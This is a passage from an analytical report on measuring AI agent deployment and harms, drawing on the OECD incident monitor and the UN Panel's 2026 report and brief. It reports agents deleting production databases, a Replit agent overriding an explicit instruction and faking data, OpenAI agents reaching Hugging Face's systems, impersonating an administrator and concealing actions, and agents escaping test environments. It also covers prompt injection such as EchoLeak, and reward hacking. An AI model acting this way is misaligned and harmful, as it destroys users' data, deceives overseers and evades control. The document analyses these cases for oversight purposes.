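A third model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and adds labels for the type of harm, severity, industry, country and affected groups. It uses three articles from different outlets, which AIM picks by the outlets' rank in their own countries. AIM then finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, AIM publishes a new entry. The OECD describes no human review at any of these steps and states that it does not itself verify the news reports.

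The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, so AIM is much faster than any survey. It is unclear how many entries it produces. The methodology page gives an average of about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. *The Hidden Impact of Global Tech Economy*, an account of a talk by Marko Grobelnik, who co-chairs the OECD's expert group on incidents, gives 15 to 25. AIM can't have averaged 30 new entries a day since November 2024, when the OECD introduced the current method, because that would total almost 23,000, more than the whole database, which also includes older cases. The figure of 30 may count events before AIM merges similar ones.

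Changes in the method also affect the series. Before November 2024, AIM used traditional machine learning, and the OECD is still relabelling the older entries. The method seems to have changed again since the OECD wrote the methodology page. Explanations in recent entries include the categories "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which are not listed on the page. If these categories now cover events that AIM used to label as hazards, the hazard count could fall without any change in the world.

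### What counts as an incident

The OECD's definition of an incident requires at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

For a hazard, it is enough that one of these harms could plausibly follow.

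In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a platform for managing rentals, and all its backups. The agent was running in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), AIM's entry on the case, classifies the deletion as an incident because it harmed property and the communities that relied on the service.

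The event clearly meets the definition of an incident because the agent destroyed the data. If Cursor had blocked the command, the event would have been a hazard, since the agent could plausibly have caused that harm. It would still have been an incident if a programmer had approved the command without reading it, because the definition does not depend on how closely anyone supervised the system. A rise in incidents therefore can't show that people are supervising agents less.

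Hazards are a much looser category in practice. Of the nine entries on AIM's front page dated 2 December 2026, six are hazards, and five of those are warnings from a British minister, the Swiss financial regulator, Elon Musk, the Greek prime minister and the US National Security Agency. The entry on Musk, who spoke in interviews about the possible extinction of humanity, has the harm type "Physical (death)", but it does not clearly describe an event involving an AI system. Anyone using AIM to follow agents should count incidents and hazards separately.

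AIM can also count alleged harms as incidents. For example, it lists a lawsuit by American parents over Google's Gemini in schools, although the harm they claim has not yet been established.

### Looking for agents in the data

AIM's entries have no label for agents. The closest field is the system's task, which uses categories from an older OECD classification. The PocketOS entry lists the tasks "content generation" and "goal-driven organisation", and the second might seem a reasonable substitute for "agent".

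However, AIM labelled a very similar case differently. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, after he told it not to change any code. The agent also fabricated data to cover up the error. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the tasks as "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". A search for chatbots would therefore return this case, along with a Dutch company's lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT, but a search for goal-driven systems would miss it.

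Human editors have done better at identifying agents. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection to which anyone can submit news reports, lists the "Replit AI agent" as one of the systems involved. One of its editors, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 records added between February and April 2026 and put seven, or about 6%, in a category for agents and workflow software. They include the PocketOS case and one in which an agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. This shows that a label for agents is feasible, but the 6% is not a rate for those months, because the editors also add old cases they had missed, and Atherton put some agents used for attacks under cybersecurity.

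In a paper on trends in AIM's data, published on 10 February 2026, the OECD sorted the media reports into 14 thematic clusters. It found that some clusters' shares of coverage are increasing, some are intermittent and some are declining. The paper's summary lists synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health among the themes, but does not mention agents. Reports about agents would be spread across themes like these. For example, a report of an agent emailing a patient's file to a stranger could appear under privacy or health, and a report of an agent breaking into a bank's systems would appear under cyberattacks.

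Because the shares must add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even when the number of reports about it rises. If reports about a theme rise from 50 out of 1,000 to 75 out of 2,000, its share falls from 5% to 3.75%, although the number of reports has grown by half.

### How the news distorts the count

Press interest affects every number in AIM. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny. To allow for this, the OECD shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. On AIM's front page, it notes that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. The percentage helps somewhat, but it would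 also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Coverage also varies across countries and languages. Event Registry monitors news in at least 50 languages, but Grobelnik reportedly acknowledged in his talk that AIM may miss smaller events and those not reported in English. In early 2026 Atherton searched news outlets and fact-checking services in Southeastern Europe and found a series of fake medical advertisements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. Entries from such countries may increase only because someone has started looking there.

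AIM counts some events twice. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. One entry dated 2 December 2026 concerns Anthropic's use of pirated books and the resulting $1.5 billion settlement, in connection with a Croatian novelist. Anthropic agreed to the settlement in 2025, so AIM has probably counted it before. Another entry from the same day is a hazard based on a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts, which he gave after an AI-assisted attack disrupted welfare and pension services. The attack itself meets the definition of an incident, so it can add to both the incident and hazard totals.

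AIM may also count many incidents as one, and this error may matter more for agents. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines reports from several developers in a single entry. One flaw in a widely used model can cause the same damage for many customers, and if AIM counts all of it once, the number of entries could stay flat while the number of victims grows.

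Entries can also be out of date. AIM's explanation for the Replit case mentions "permanent data loss", but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. AIM generates the summary and labels when it adds an entry, so later corrections may not appear in it.

The largest gap is probably events that never become public. The OECD expects media reports to cover only a small subset of incidents. A firm that restores a deleted database from a backup within an hour has no reason to tell a journalist. If the OpenAI agents that escaped their restrictions in 2026 had affected only OpenAI's own systems, outsiders might never have heard about it. Laws in the EU and California require developers to report some incidents to the authorities, but Booth notes that only the most serious ones meet the threshold.

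### Twice the incidents, half the rate

Even a perfect count of incidents would still lack a denominator. In the following invented example, incidents double while use quadruples.

| Invented figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that agents carry out | 10 million | 40 million |
| Agent incidents in the news | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 5 |
| All AI events in the news | 10,000 | 16,000 |
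| Agent incidents as a share of AI events | 1% | 1.25% |

Suppose that in one year the number of reported agent incidents doubles, the number of tasks agents perform quadruples, and the amount of AI news grows but less than doubles. A given task is then half as likely to lead to a reported incident, so it would be a mistake to conclude that agents had become more dangerous. A newspaper could still truthfully report that incidents had doubled, and a chart like AIM's, which divides incidents by the amount of AI news, would also show an increase. The doubling would still matter to anyone who has to compensate the victims.

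The lower rate could be misleading too. Suppose journalists covered half of all harmful events in year 1 but only a quarter in year 2, because they no longer considered events such as a deleted database newsworthy. There would then have been 200 harmful events in year 1 and 800 in year 2, or 20 per million tasks in both years. To tell these situations apart, the OECD would need to know how many tasks agents carry out and what share of harmful events the press reports. AIM collects neither figure. Developers could supply the number of tasks, and investigators could estimate the share reported by checking a sample of companies' internal records against the news.

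### Labour incidents in two databases

The choice of database can also change the result. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for incidents affecting workers in both AIM and the AI Incident Database. Filtering AIM by its label for affected workers returned 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports for the United States between January 2023 and August 2024. The AI Incident Database had no such filter, so Ledford searched all of its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "firing", read the results and kept 57.

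Much of this tenfold difference comes from what each set includes. Ledford kept only workplace harms that had already occurred, whereas AIM classified 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats. Without those threats, AIM would still have 390 incidents, nearly seven times Ledford's count. AIM's label is also very broad, covering both people whose jobs AI replaces and the engineers who build AI. Ledford suspects that entertainment is overrepresented, partly because the Hollywood strikes received so much coverage. He collected the data before AIM switched to language models, so the exact figures may no longer hold, but AIM still relies on news reports.

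Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed and reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on labour. Both are probably even less suited to tracking agents, because AIM has a label for workers but none for agents.

A keyword search would be a poor substitute for a label. In Ledford's test, "scheduling" matched six incidents, all concerning labour, but that was only about a tenth of the 57 labour incidents. "Compensation" matched 11 of the 57, along with 22 incidents unrelated to labour. Searches for agents would involve the same trade-off, because journalists and AIM use many words for them. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Claude Code wiped a website's live systems and backups during a server migration. Across this case and three similar deletions, involving PocketOS, Replit and GPT-5.6, AIM's titles use "assistant",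 "agent", "tool" and "model" for the software.

### What public reports leave out

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public data are not enough to explain why an agent failed. Drawing on accident research in fields such as aviation, they divide possible causes into three groups. System factors, such as the training data or the software around the model, come from development. Contextual factors, including the task, the tools and any malicious text the agent encounters, come from the particular use. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action or carries it out. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term "cognitive errors" does not imply a human-like mind.

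The PocketOS case shows why the distinction is useful. According to AIM's summary, the deletion happened because the agent misinterpreted its task, which is a cognitive error. But the agent also had enough access to delete the backups, which is a contextual factor, and the software around the model may have had no check on destructive commands, which would be a system factor. A better model would address the first, narrower permissions the second, and a confirmation step the third. AIM's entry does not contain enough information to choose among these remedies.

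Investigators would need three kinds of evidence: logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions; documentation of the system and its recent changes; and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate how public accounts can lack this evidence. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public accounts do not show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

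Such evidence is not public, for good reasons. Logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, and companies may delete them quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to store nothing. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always accurately describe how it reached its answer. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that companies keep the full versions for investigators who ask for them.

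Counting incidents takes much less information than explaining them, and Ezell and colleagues accept that public databases can help identify broad trends. But news stories rarely describe systematically how autonomously agents operate in use. The logs that investigators need would also record approvals.

### The common reporting framework

To address the limits of news data, the OECD developed a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) takes 88 criteria from four existing sources, including AIM and the AI Incident Database, and reduces them to 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

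Several of the optional criteria would help with tracking agents. Submitters can give the system's name and version, say how widely it is deployed and indicate whether several AI systems interacted. They can also choose the system's "maximum autonomy level" from four options that match the levels of action autonomy in the OECD's later paper on agents. This field is the most important one for tracking agents, but submitters can leave it blank, and "maximum" refers to what the system can do. An agent that can run unattended would get the highest level even if its user had approved every step during the incident.

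The form does not ask for logs or for a list of the tools and permissions the agent had. Perset and colleagues suggest that separate guidelines could be used to collect information about causes from those with privileged access. The framework would therefore meet only some of Ezell and colleagues' demands, even if everyone used it.

So far the framework's main user appears to be the OECD itself, which takes some of AIM's labels from it. The PocketOS entry, for instance, has labels for harm, industry, affected groups, business function and task, but none for autonomy. Perset and colleagues wrote the framework for governments, national authorities and others. They encourage authorities that monitor incidents to test it, but do not name any that have. The OECD promised in *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post about the framework, that AIM would gradually include incidents submitted by outside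 stakeholders. The methodology page still describes that process as under development.

National authorities don't have to wait for it, because Perset and colleagues expressly allow other reporting schemes to make more of the criteria mandatory. An authority could require the autonomy level from the start and ask for the level at which the agent was actually running when the harm occurred.

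## The United Nations panel's 2026 report and its brief on agents

The UN Panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers AI as a whole, including agents. Its thematic brief of 21 September is about a single incident, whereas the OECD's incident monitor covers thousands of events in a few lines each. Both UN texts draw on other people's research, but they support different conclusions about deployment.

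### How the Panel works

General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Panel in August 2025, and the Assembly appointed its 40 members the following February. The members serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", they each promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, so a country can't order its national on the Panel to soften a paragraph about agents.

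The annual report must be "policy-relevant" but not prescriptive, and this rule is hard to follow. In the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. In the brief, the panel reviews options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power but recommends none of them.

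Thematic briefs let the Panel respond to events between annual reports. In July it listed possible subjects, including child safety, the environment and financial markets. The list was open-ended and did not mention agents, but the first brief, which followed the incident at OpenAI, was about them. Because the Panel can choose subjects as events occur, the briefs are useful as warnings. However, a series of briefs on whatever seems most urgent will not track any one quantity.

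The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. According to the Panel's press release for the brief, the secretariat gives logistical, administrative and, on request, substantive support. It does not direct the scientific work or approve the findings. However, the preliminary report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, along with three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting and answered to the Panel on content.

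The Panel's members had about three months to write the preliminary report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The text represents their broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. The Panel says it will consult outside experts more widely at a later stage, whereas the International AI Safety Report goes through two rounds of outside review before publication. In its July press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its first comprehensive report will come in 2027, so some of the weaknesses below may be due to this report being preliminary.

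### Agents in the preliminary report

The Panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. A coding assistant that asks before every action is a borderline case under this and several other official definitions, because it plans and uses tools but arguably does not act autonomously. The Panel applies the term "agentic AI" to systems that browse the web, run code or operate whole computers, whether or not they work with other agents, whereas the OECD reserves it for several co-ordinated agents.

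Most of the material on agents covers what they can do and why existing oversight does not fit them. In one set of tests, agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including the model, its tools, its environment and its users. People who track deployment also need to account for all of these parts.

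The most widely quoted figure is that the length of certain software tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. In the executive summary, which has no references, the Panel attributes this figure to "one study". The figure is probably based on a chart later in the report, which the Panel adapted from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI progress. The chart uses METR's time horizons and shows a doubling every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months since then.

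If the range of "four to seven months" is based on the chart, it reflects doubling times in two periods, not a margin of error. A government that read it as uncertainty would probably plan for a rate in the middle, while one that saw the chart would plan for the faster rate, at which horizons grow about sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.6) ≈ 6.1), compared with three and a half times at the slower rate. The chart does not explain why the range starts at four months, since 4.6 rounds to five.

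A Reuters story by Le Poidevin attributes to the report the finding that AI's "task complexity" is doubling every four to seven months. It leaves out a further detail, that the figure covers only certain software tasks, so a reader could think it also applies to nursing or legal advice.

### Following the statements to their sources

Several statements in the preliminary report could be read as evidence of deployment, but most concern something else or have no source.

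| Statement in the preliminary report | What the Panel cites for it | Quantity it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The shift towards AI agents is under way | No reference | Adoption |
| Agentic capabilities are becoming the norm | No reference | Capability, perhaps adoption |
| The length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months | "One study"; a later chart uses METR's data | Capability |
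| Agents act with increasing autonomy, which entails less human oversight | A paper on how to characterise agents | Autonomy, but not clearly autonomy in use |
| AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code | One company's blog post | Adoption of AI in general |
| Attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | A study of attacks on coding tools | Possible harm |
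| Evidence is accumulating of agents that violate instructions | No reference | Harm or possible harm |

The 75% figure is weaker evidence of deployment than it looks. Its only reference is an April 2026 blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, so the Panel has generalized one company's announcement to AI developers as a whole. The figure also covers all AI-generated code, whether an engineer accepted it line by line or an agent wrote a whole program overnight, and only the second would indicate high autonomy in use. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel advises caution with headline deployment figures because companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and that advice applies to this figure too.

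The 84% figure comes from research on hidden instructions in the material that coding agents read. It is the highest success rate the researchers found. The number of successful real-world attacks also depends on how many people use such agents and how often attackers try. The Panel calls the agents "widely used" in one chapter and "widely deployed" in another, but gives no number of users in either.

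On autonomy, the Panel cites *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a 2025 paper by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. As its title indicates, the paper is about how to describe agents. Such a description can help a survey team write good questions about supervision, but it can't show that people supervise agents less than they did a year ago.

Some of the evidence on benefits is less closely connected to agents than the executive summary implies. In the summary, the Panel writes that agentic systems in automated chemistry laboratories have increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body of the report, the Panel describes the same result as a tenfold increase in data throughput, which does not necessarily make discovery ten times as fast. The paragraph on agents also includes a reduction of roughly 60% in the work of screening scientific literature. The source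 is a 2024 *Journal of Dentistry* article about the efficiency of AI in screening articles, and the Panel itself describes the work as "AI-assisted".

The reference list overlaps with those of the other assessments. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report at least six times as number 21 and lists it again as number 10, so a count of the references would include it twice. The Panel also cites the second edition of the AI Agent Index, a database of agent products, but only to support a point about evaluation. The index would have been more useful in the discussion of deployment, since it lists basic facts about agent use that nobody has established.

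The Panel names seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as productivity, labour markets and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but agent use is not one of them. The omission matters because researchers and funders may use such a list to decide what to study. The Panel comes closest to addressing this gap in its chapter on the economy, where it warns that AI's effects will remain hard to measure unless countries update their statistical systems and developers give those systems more access for measurement. Asking for the same access to data on agents would be a small step.

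The preliminary report is also inconsistent about how far deployment has gone. The Panel describes agentic capabilities as "becoming the norm" at the start of one chapter, but lists "early agentic systems handling real-world tasks" among short-term developments at its end. The two descriptions could apply to different sectors, but the Panel does not break agent use down by sector.

### The brief and its evidence

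The thematic brief avoids some of these problems because it concerns a specific incident, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI reached another company's systems without human direction. The Panel published its assessment as an "advance unedited version", which it can still revise.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its page about the brief that the evidence comes from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. OpenAI trained the agents, holds most of the records and has a reputation to protect, while Hugging Face suffered the intrusion and has its own records. A fact that both companies confirm is therefore more reliable than one that only OpenAI reports. Outsiders can study the agents' training and written reasoning only if OpenAI lets them, so these are harder to check.

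METR's investigation partly solved this problem. According to METR's description, quoted in Pacifici (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR adds that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. The investigators' independence is valuable because they do not work for OpenAI and could contradict its account. But they depended on OpenAI for access, and six days is a short time to investigate a complicated case.

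METR supplies key evidence on agents for both of the Panel's texts. The time horizons in the preliminary report are METR's, and Ajeya Cotra, who was one of the two METR employees at OpenAI, has also written about them. This overlap is no reason to doubt the findings, but it means the brief is not independent confirmation of the July report.

The Panel uses earlier research to explain how ordinary training could produce behaviour like that seen in the incident. This research includes work on reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. The Panel discusses separately what more capable agents might do later.

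### What one case can show about a trend

The Panel uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Before 2026, a sceptic could argue that this was confined to thought experiments and laboratory studies, a claim that a single well-documented case can refute. Bengio argues in the press release that the three conditions for loss of control, which closely match those in the International AI Safety Report, have now come together in a real system. The agents were in a developer's evaluation, so the setting was partly a laboratory, but they reached real systems.

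A case can also show how something went wrong, which a count can't. Investigators can ask what access the agents had, which safeguard failed first and how long it took people to notice. Regulators could put these questions on a reporting form, which would make later cases comparable.

The case is much weaker as evidence of frequency. If such incidents occur independently, observing one in a year is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. If three comparable incidents came to light the following year, the increase could still be due to chance. With the same risk and the same amount of agent use in both years, there is about a 31% probability (5/16) that at least three of four incidents would fall in the second year. If agent use had tripled, three incidents would match an unchanged rate per unit of use.

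The Panel gives no estimate of the probability or timing of severe loss of control, and says this uncertainty is not evidence that agents will remain controllable. Both positions seem right. Bengio goes a little further, calling the incident "not an isolated observation" of misaligned goals. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* supports him, reporting that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

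Forty-four incidents are too many to be a one-off. They could form a data series if METR published their dates, a fixed rule for including cases, and the number of agent runs they came from. Without those, a higher total next year could mean only that METR had looked harder or that developers had become more open. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically.

Of the four quantities, the incident is evidence about harm and, to a lesser extent, autonomy in use. OpenAI let agents work without directing each step, but it did so as part of training and testing them, which does not show how much freedom a bank or a hospital gives its agents. The incident is not evidence about adoption.

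### The criticism of the brief

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, published soon after the brief, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise its choice of case, its language about agents, its treatment of corporate liability and the Panel's lack of transparency. The Panel does not appear to have published a reply, but the brief and its press release already address some of these points.

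Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident and why it treated it as a problem of agentic AI. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. The Panel partly agrees. Its press release describes neglected cybersecurity practices as the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but also raises the more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

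One case can't show how much each factor contributed, because the weak controls and the unwanted behaviour occurred together. Researchers would have to vary the controls and the training separately, for example by running the same agents under strict controls and differently trained agents under the original controls. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to have the access needed for such work, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

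The incident the Panel chose is also atypical, because it is striking and unusually well documented. That is acceptable in a warning, but measuring a trend requires selecting cases by a rule that does not depend on how alarming they are.

In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as several AI "civilizations", and critics objected that this language drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) agrees with the critics about accountability but argues that human-like language helps people without technical training understand why the incident matters.

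The Panel states in the brief that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, do not imply human-like minds, and refer to behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel does not keep to this. They quote passages in which agents recognise a safety conflict or "willingly" risk their own reward for the benefit of the group. In the second passage, the Panel could have written instead, with little loss, that some agents took actions that risked their reward and could help other agents, and that the word "sacrifice" appeared in their output. Readers could then check the description against the logs.

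Tucker and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the system did not fail technically at all. They argue that its developers gave it a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. But this is close to what the Panel means by misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. A system can do what its training rewarded and still do something its developers did not want. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to describe the result as a property of the agent or as a mistake by the company. Tucker and colleagues' warning that the agents' written reasoning may not reveal an intention is sounder, although such text can still help predict what a system will do next, and researchers can test how well it does so.

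Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had raised a similar objection to the July report by comparing successive official definitions of AI. The OECD's 2019 definition refers to "human-defined objectives", its 2023 revision refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and the Panel's definition mentions no objectives. The Panel's definition of an agent does mention goals, but not who sets them. This matters for tracking because a definition that treats autonomy only as a feature of the software gives nobody a reason to record who granted an agent its permissions.

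The charge that the Panel neglects liability is somewhat overstated. As Tucker and colleagues themselves report, the Panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity. It then lists the difficulties of proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. It also discusses how insurers could encourage prevention. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to give liability more weight, because liability for misconduct would justify action without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. That argument is a good one for regulators, who can act on a security failure whatever they think about extinction. The Panel's mandate prevents it from prescribing a liability rule, but it could have reviewed how existing law applies to the companies involved.

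The charge of opacity is partly fair. The Panel publishes the names of its members, secretariat staff and donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund). But the preliminary report does not identify who drafted each chapter, list any outside reviewers or record which members disagreed with which findings, even though the Panel says its mandate includes documenting disagreement. Readers can't tell whether all 40 members accepted that agentic capabilities are becoming the norm, or whether those who study labour markets or security had doubts. The Panel could fix much of this in its 2027 report by naming the drafting groups and publishing the main dissenting views.

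## How old the evidence is when it is published and read

When the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in February, its newest evidence was about two months old. By December 2026 that evidence was a year old, and no newer edition had replaced it. The UN Panel and the OECD publish on different schedules, so a government comparing all three is using evidence from different dates.

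### The timetable

Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. The UN Panel's preliminary report has references dated up to at least 28 May 2026, which gives a rough cut-off for its evidence.

| Publication | Newest evidence | Published | Next issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Report, First Key Update | No cut-off known | 15 October 2025 | 41 days later |
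| The Report, Second Key Update | No cut-off known | 25 November 2025 | 70 days later |
| The Report, 2026 edition | November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | No date known |
| OECD paper on agents | Mid-2025, for the developer survey and software count | 13 February 2026 | No date known |
| UN Panel, preliminary report | At least 28 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Annual report planned for May 2027 |
| UN Panel, thematic brief | Summer 2026 | 21 September 2026 | Revised versions at any time |
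| OECD, AIM | News of events one to four days old | Daily | The next day |

The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) was the second of two since January 2025, according to the Australian government's page on it, and no third appears to have followed by 5 December 2026. The next full edition has no public date, but the first two came out about a year apart, so a third might be expected in early 2027. On future reports, the British government's page for the 2025 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, includes only a statement that they will appear on the series' website. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), an account of a session at the India summit in February, mentions a pledge of continued support for such reporting.

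The Report's two Key Updates and its 2026 edition all appeared within 111 days and used evidence from 2025 or earlier. There was no update in the following ten months, during which agents improved a great deal.

### Three delays

The first delay is the time between an event and the first public source about it. OpenAI agents had been using an old German-language wiki as a message board, and on 26 May 2026 they began making some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, wrote on 9 September that the case had become public only a few days earlier, although OpenAI had apparently known about it for months. The delay was more than three months. The UN Panel published its preliminary report in the middle of that period, so it could not have covered the case.

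The first delay is the time between a use of agents and the first public report of it. Ordinary uses may never be reported, because a firm that starts letting its agent make payments without approval has no reason to tell anybody.

The second delay is between the publication of a source and of the assessment that uses it. For the newest sources, it was at least 65 days in the 2026 edition and as little as 34 days in the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel also used METR's web page as it stood on 8 May, 54 days before the report was published, and a study of attacks on coding agents from September 2025, nine months before it.

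The date in a reference can make evidence look newer than it is. The Panel cites Kwa and colleagues' paper on time horizons as a 2026 publication, because the conference volume has that date. The same reference list shows that METR published the research on 19 March 2025, more than 15 months before the preliminary report.

The third delay is the time between an assessment's publication and when someone reads it. Both bodies keep it short for some readers by publishing just before a large meeting. The preliminary report came out five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and the 2026 edition's findings would inform the India summit later that month, according to AAP's press release. If an official opens the 2026 edition in December to draft a rule on agents, the evidence will be ten months older than it was at the summit.

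Language can add to the third delay. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in six languages, but the full text only in English and French. Readers of the other four languages get the summary without the references that would show how old each claim is.

Web pages can also make a text look newer than it is. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists its page on the First Key Update as updated on 1 June 2026, but the findings on the page are from October 2025.

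### How much an old figure understates

If a quantity doubles every D months, evidence that is L months old understates it by this factor:

2^(L/D)

The UN Panel puts the doubling time of task length at four to seven months. For a reader of the 2026 edition, L starts at the evidence cut-off, not the publication date.

| When someone uses the 2026 edition | L | Factor if D = 7 | Factor if D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
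| At publication, February 2026 | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| When the UN Panel cites it, July 2026 | 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| December 2026 | 12 months | 3.3 | 8.0 |

The formula also shows how long a figure remains usable. If a government can accept figures that are too low by a factor of up to 1.5, their maximum age is D × log₂ 1.5, which is 4.1 months for the slower doubling time and 2.3 months for the faster one. The 2026 edition's figures on task length were already two months old when it appeared, so they would have stayed within the limit until early April at the slower doubling time and for about a week at the faster one.

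Later measurements allow a rough check of the formula. The edition's 50% time horizon of just over two hours probably belongs to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the figure was already six months old at publication. By November 2026, according to Faisal's article, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had grown about 17-fold in 15 months. Part of that growth comes from METR's change of test tasks in January, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and allowing for it leaves growth of about 11-fold. The formula gives 4.4-fold growth over 15 months if D is seven months and 13.5-fold if D is four, so a government that had planned for the faster rate would have been much closer.

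Both values of D describe the length of tasks that agents complete in tests. No comparable rate for deployment is known, and using the test rates instead would be a mistake. Many deployment figures are shares, which can't keep doubling. For example, the share of Stack Overflow's respondents who use agents at work nearly doubled to 59% in 2026, so it can't double again. An old adoption figure may be slightly or far too low, or it may be too high if firms have since stopped using agents.

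### Can agents carry out multi-day projects?

Statements without numbers also go out of date. In a table of what general-purpose AI can and cannot do, Bengio and colleagues list "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things most experts agree it cannot do. The entry was reasonable, because the best agents at the time had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about two hours.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a project that seems to contradict the statement. Sumner moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. This was a multi-day project, but it was not independent, so it does not contradict the statement when read literally.

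It holds up only narrowly, though. If the new version is about as long as the old one, Claude produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. To check them all, one person working ten hours a day would have had to read about 80 lines a minute, so the engineer can't have carefully reviewed every line. A better test would be how often the engineer had to correct or redirect the work. A port is also a favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. A project with unclear or changing goals would be harder to leave to an agent.

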